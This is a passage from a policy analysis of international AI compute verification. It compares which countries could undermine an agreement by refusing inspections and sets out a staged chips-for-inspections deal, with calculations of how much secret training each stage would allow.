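Compute verification would also have to keep up with the hardware, because AI chips lose much of their value within several years, while uranium stays dangerous for longer than any government lasts. A supplier would have to keep delivering new chips, and inspectors would have to keep returning, because what they knew about old chips would be little help in assessing new ones. Either side could suspend cooperation if the other stopped, but Brazil would find it much harder to withdraw from an Additional Protocol after accepting one.

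### Who could make refusal costly?

A state's refusal matters to other countries if the state has enough computing power to train dangerous models, or if foreign companies could use its data centres to escape inspection. Its political influence also matters, though less directly. Governments publish few reliable figures on advanced chips, so the comparison below is approximate.

| Country | Advanced compute hosted | Alternatives to American suppliers | Domestic ambitions | Cost to others if it refused |
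|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Substantial and growing | Limited by its distrust of China | National models, large data centres, leadership of the Global South | High, and rising |
| Brazil | Moderate | China, though large chip supplies are uncertain | A national AI plan and "digital sovereignty" | Moderate, mainly political |
| UAE | Large for its size | China, but at the risk of losing American chips | To be a world centre for AI and invest abroad | High |
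| Malaysia | Large, much of it for foreign customers | China | To be a regional data-centre hub | High if foreign developers moved work there |
| Egypt | Small | China | Skills and digital services | Low |
| Kenya | Small | China and the UAE | AI in public services, a regional role | Low |

The UAE could do the most with its computing resources. The United States has authorised G42 to buy 35,000 chips. Even if they ran only as fast as the older H100, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 hours. The UAE has also told the UN that it is investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America, so its decisions could affect data centres there.

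But the UAE seems unlikely to refuse. It accepted American conditions to get nuclear cooperation, and did so again to get chips. It prefers to trade its cooperation for benefits, and so far it has received what it was promised.

Malaysia could cause more trouble, mainly because many foreign companies rent or build data centres in the southern state of Johor, near Singapore. If Malaysia stayed outside an agreement, a developer could move its largest training runs there. The United States could respond by cutting off new chips, but chips already in Malaysia would keep working for years. Malaysia's government would also risk losing the foreign investment that makes Johor important, so it would probably bargain over terms instead of refusing altogether.

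India is in the strongest position to hold out. By late 2025 its government had assembled about 38,000 AI chips that researchers and companies could rent at subsidised prices. The November chip licences do not apply to it, and American companies want access to its market. Unlike Egypt, India stayed out of the NPT, and it still won an exemption from the suppliers' rules. Its officials could reasonably expect that a large country which waits long enough will get special terms.

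Brazil would matter more as an example to other countries than as a place to train dangerous models. Its government launched a 2024–2028 AI plan worth 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, and in February described digital sovereignty as one of its guiding principles (Udaya News' *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty* (2026)). It already faces American chip licences, so threatening to restrict supplies would be less effective than before November. Brazil also has experience arguing against unequal inspections. But its own AI plans would suffer without large supplies of chips.

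Egypt and Kenya could refuse verification without much effect on anyone else's safety, at least while they have few chips. Kenya would have little reason to refuse. It asked in Geneva for a "common baseline for safety" along with affordable compute, and plans to train 20,000 public officials in AI governance by 2027. Egypt's position is harder to predict because it has often withheld agreement on one issue to press another. Even if the great powers offered it a benefit such as computing power, it might also demand concessions on Israel.

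Small countries would matter more under a limit as strict as MIRI's, because even a country with no AI industry could become a place to hide prohibited chips. But refusing to join would give such a country little bargaining power, because the United States and China could restrict chip sales to it and watch for smuggling. That would probably cost them less than paying every small state to join.

### How a staged agreement could work

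The parties could try to avoid a dispute over who goes first by dividing the exchange into stages. In a hypothetical deal, a group of supplier governments offers 3,000 H100 chips to a country with no advanced chips, and each inspection duty begins only after the country has received a stated benefit.

| Stage | The suppliers first deliver | The country then accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million and training for 20 officials | A register of every advanced chip |
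| 2 | 100 chips, available to local users for 200,000 chip-hours | Location checks on every chip |
| 3 | 900 more chips, with another 400,000 chip-hours available | Reports on training runs and short-notice visits to check them |
| 4 | A strong open-weight model, and $62 million held by a third party for 2,000 more chips | Continuous monitoring, starting when the new chips are switched on |

The instalments have to be small because the country receives computing power before it accepts full inspection. The largest training run it could complete in secret is:

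secret run = chip-hours before inspections begin × operations per chip-hour

In practice an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's upper limit, takes about 694,000 chip-hours. By the end of the third delivery the country has had 600,000 chip-hours. If it secretly used them all for a single model, the run would reach about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the limit. That is still far above MIRI's approval threshold, so a very strict coalition would not accept even these instalments.

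Delivering the benefit first becomes too risky at the fourth stage, because with 3,000 chips the country could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten days. The suppliers therefore put the money beyond their own control but keep the chips until the monitoring equipment is ready. This gives the country some assurance that the suppliers will pay, without requiring them to trust it with a large unmonitored cluster.

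The country could cheat by concealing chips it already had. If it had bought 500 before signing, it could run them for the roughly 100 days that the second and third stages take and gain another 1.2 million chip-hours, enough on their own to exceed the limit. Inspectors would need manufacturers' sales records to find these chips, because the country could leave them off a self-reported register. The country could also let a foreign developer use its new cluster through a local company, or take the first 1,000 chips and then turn the inspectors away. If it turned them away, the suppliers would lose about $31 million in hardware, but they could cancel delivery of the remaining 2,000 chips.

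The suppliers could cheat by delivering chips that nobody can use. A thousand processors with unreliable electricity might count as available while local researchers got almost nothing from them. The country would prefer to count only the hours its people had used. Under that rule, though, it could keep recorded use low to delay the next inspection duty indefinitely, and run secret work on the chips that looked idle. An independent engineer could make both kinds of cheating harder by certifying that the cluster worked and that local users had access to it.

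The suppliers might also relabel commercial sales as benefits, or withdraw support after their inspectors had learned who was using the chips and for what. Even if they meant to keep the agreement, a later American government could drop a promise of chips as quickly as the Trump administration dropped Biden's export rule, so the country has good reason to insist on hardware inside its borders and money already in a third party's account.

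Someone would have to decide whether a delivery was complete. A committee with the ozone fund's voting rule, which kept donors and recipients from outvoting each other, would suit this job. It would have to work quickly, because a year-long dispute could leave 1,000 chips running without inspections, or inspectors working in a country whose promised chips had not arrived.

The agreement would be most at risk after the fourth stage, when the suppliers had delivered everything they promised. The country might then end the inspections and keep its cluster. The suppliers could reduce that risk by promising replacement chips every few years on the same terms, as long as the country still needed chips from them.
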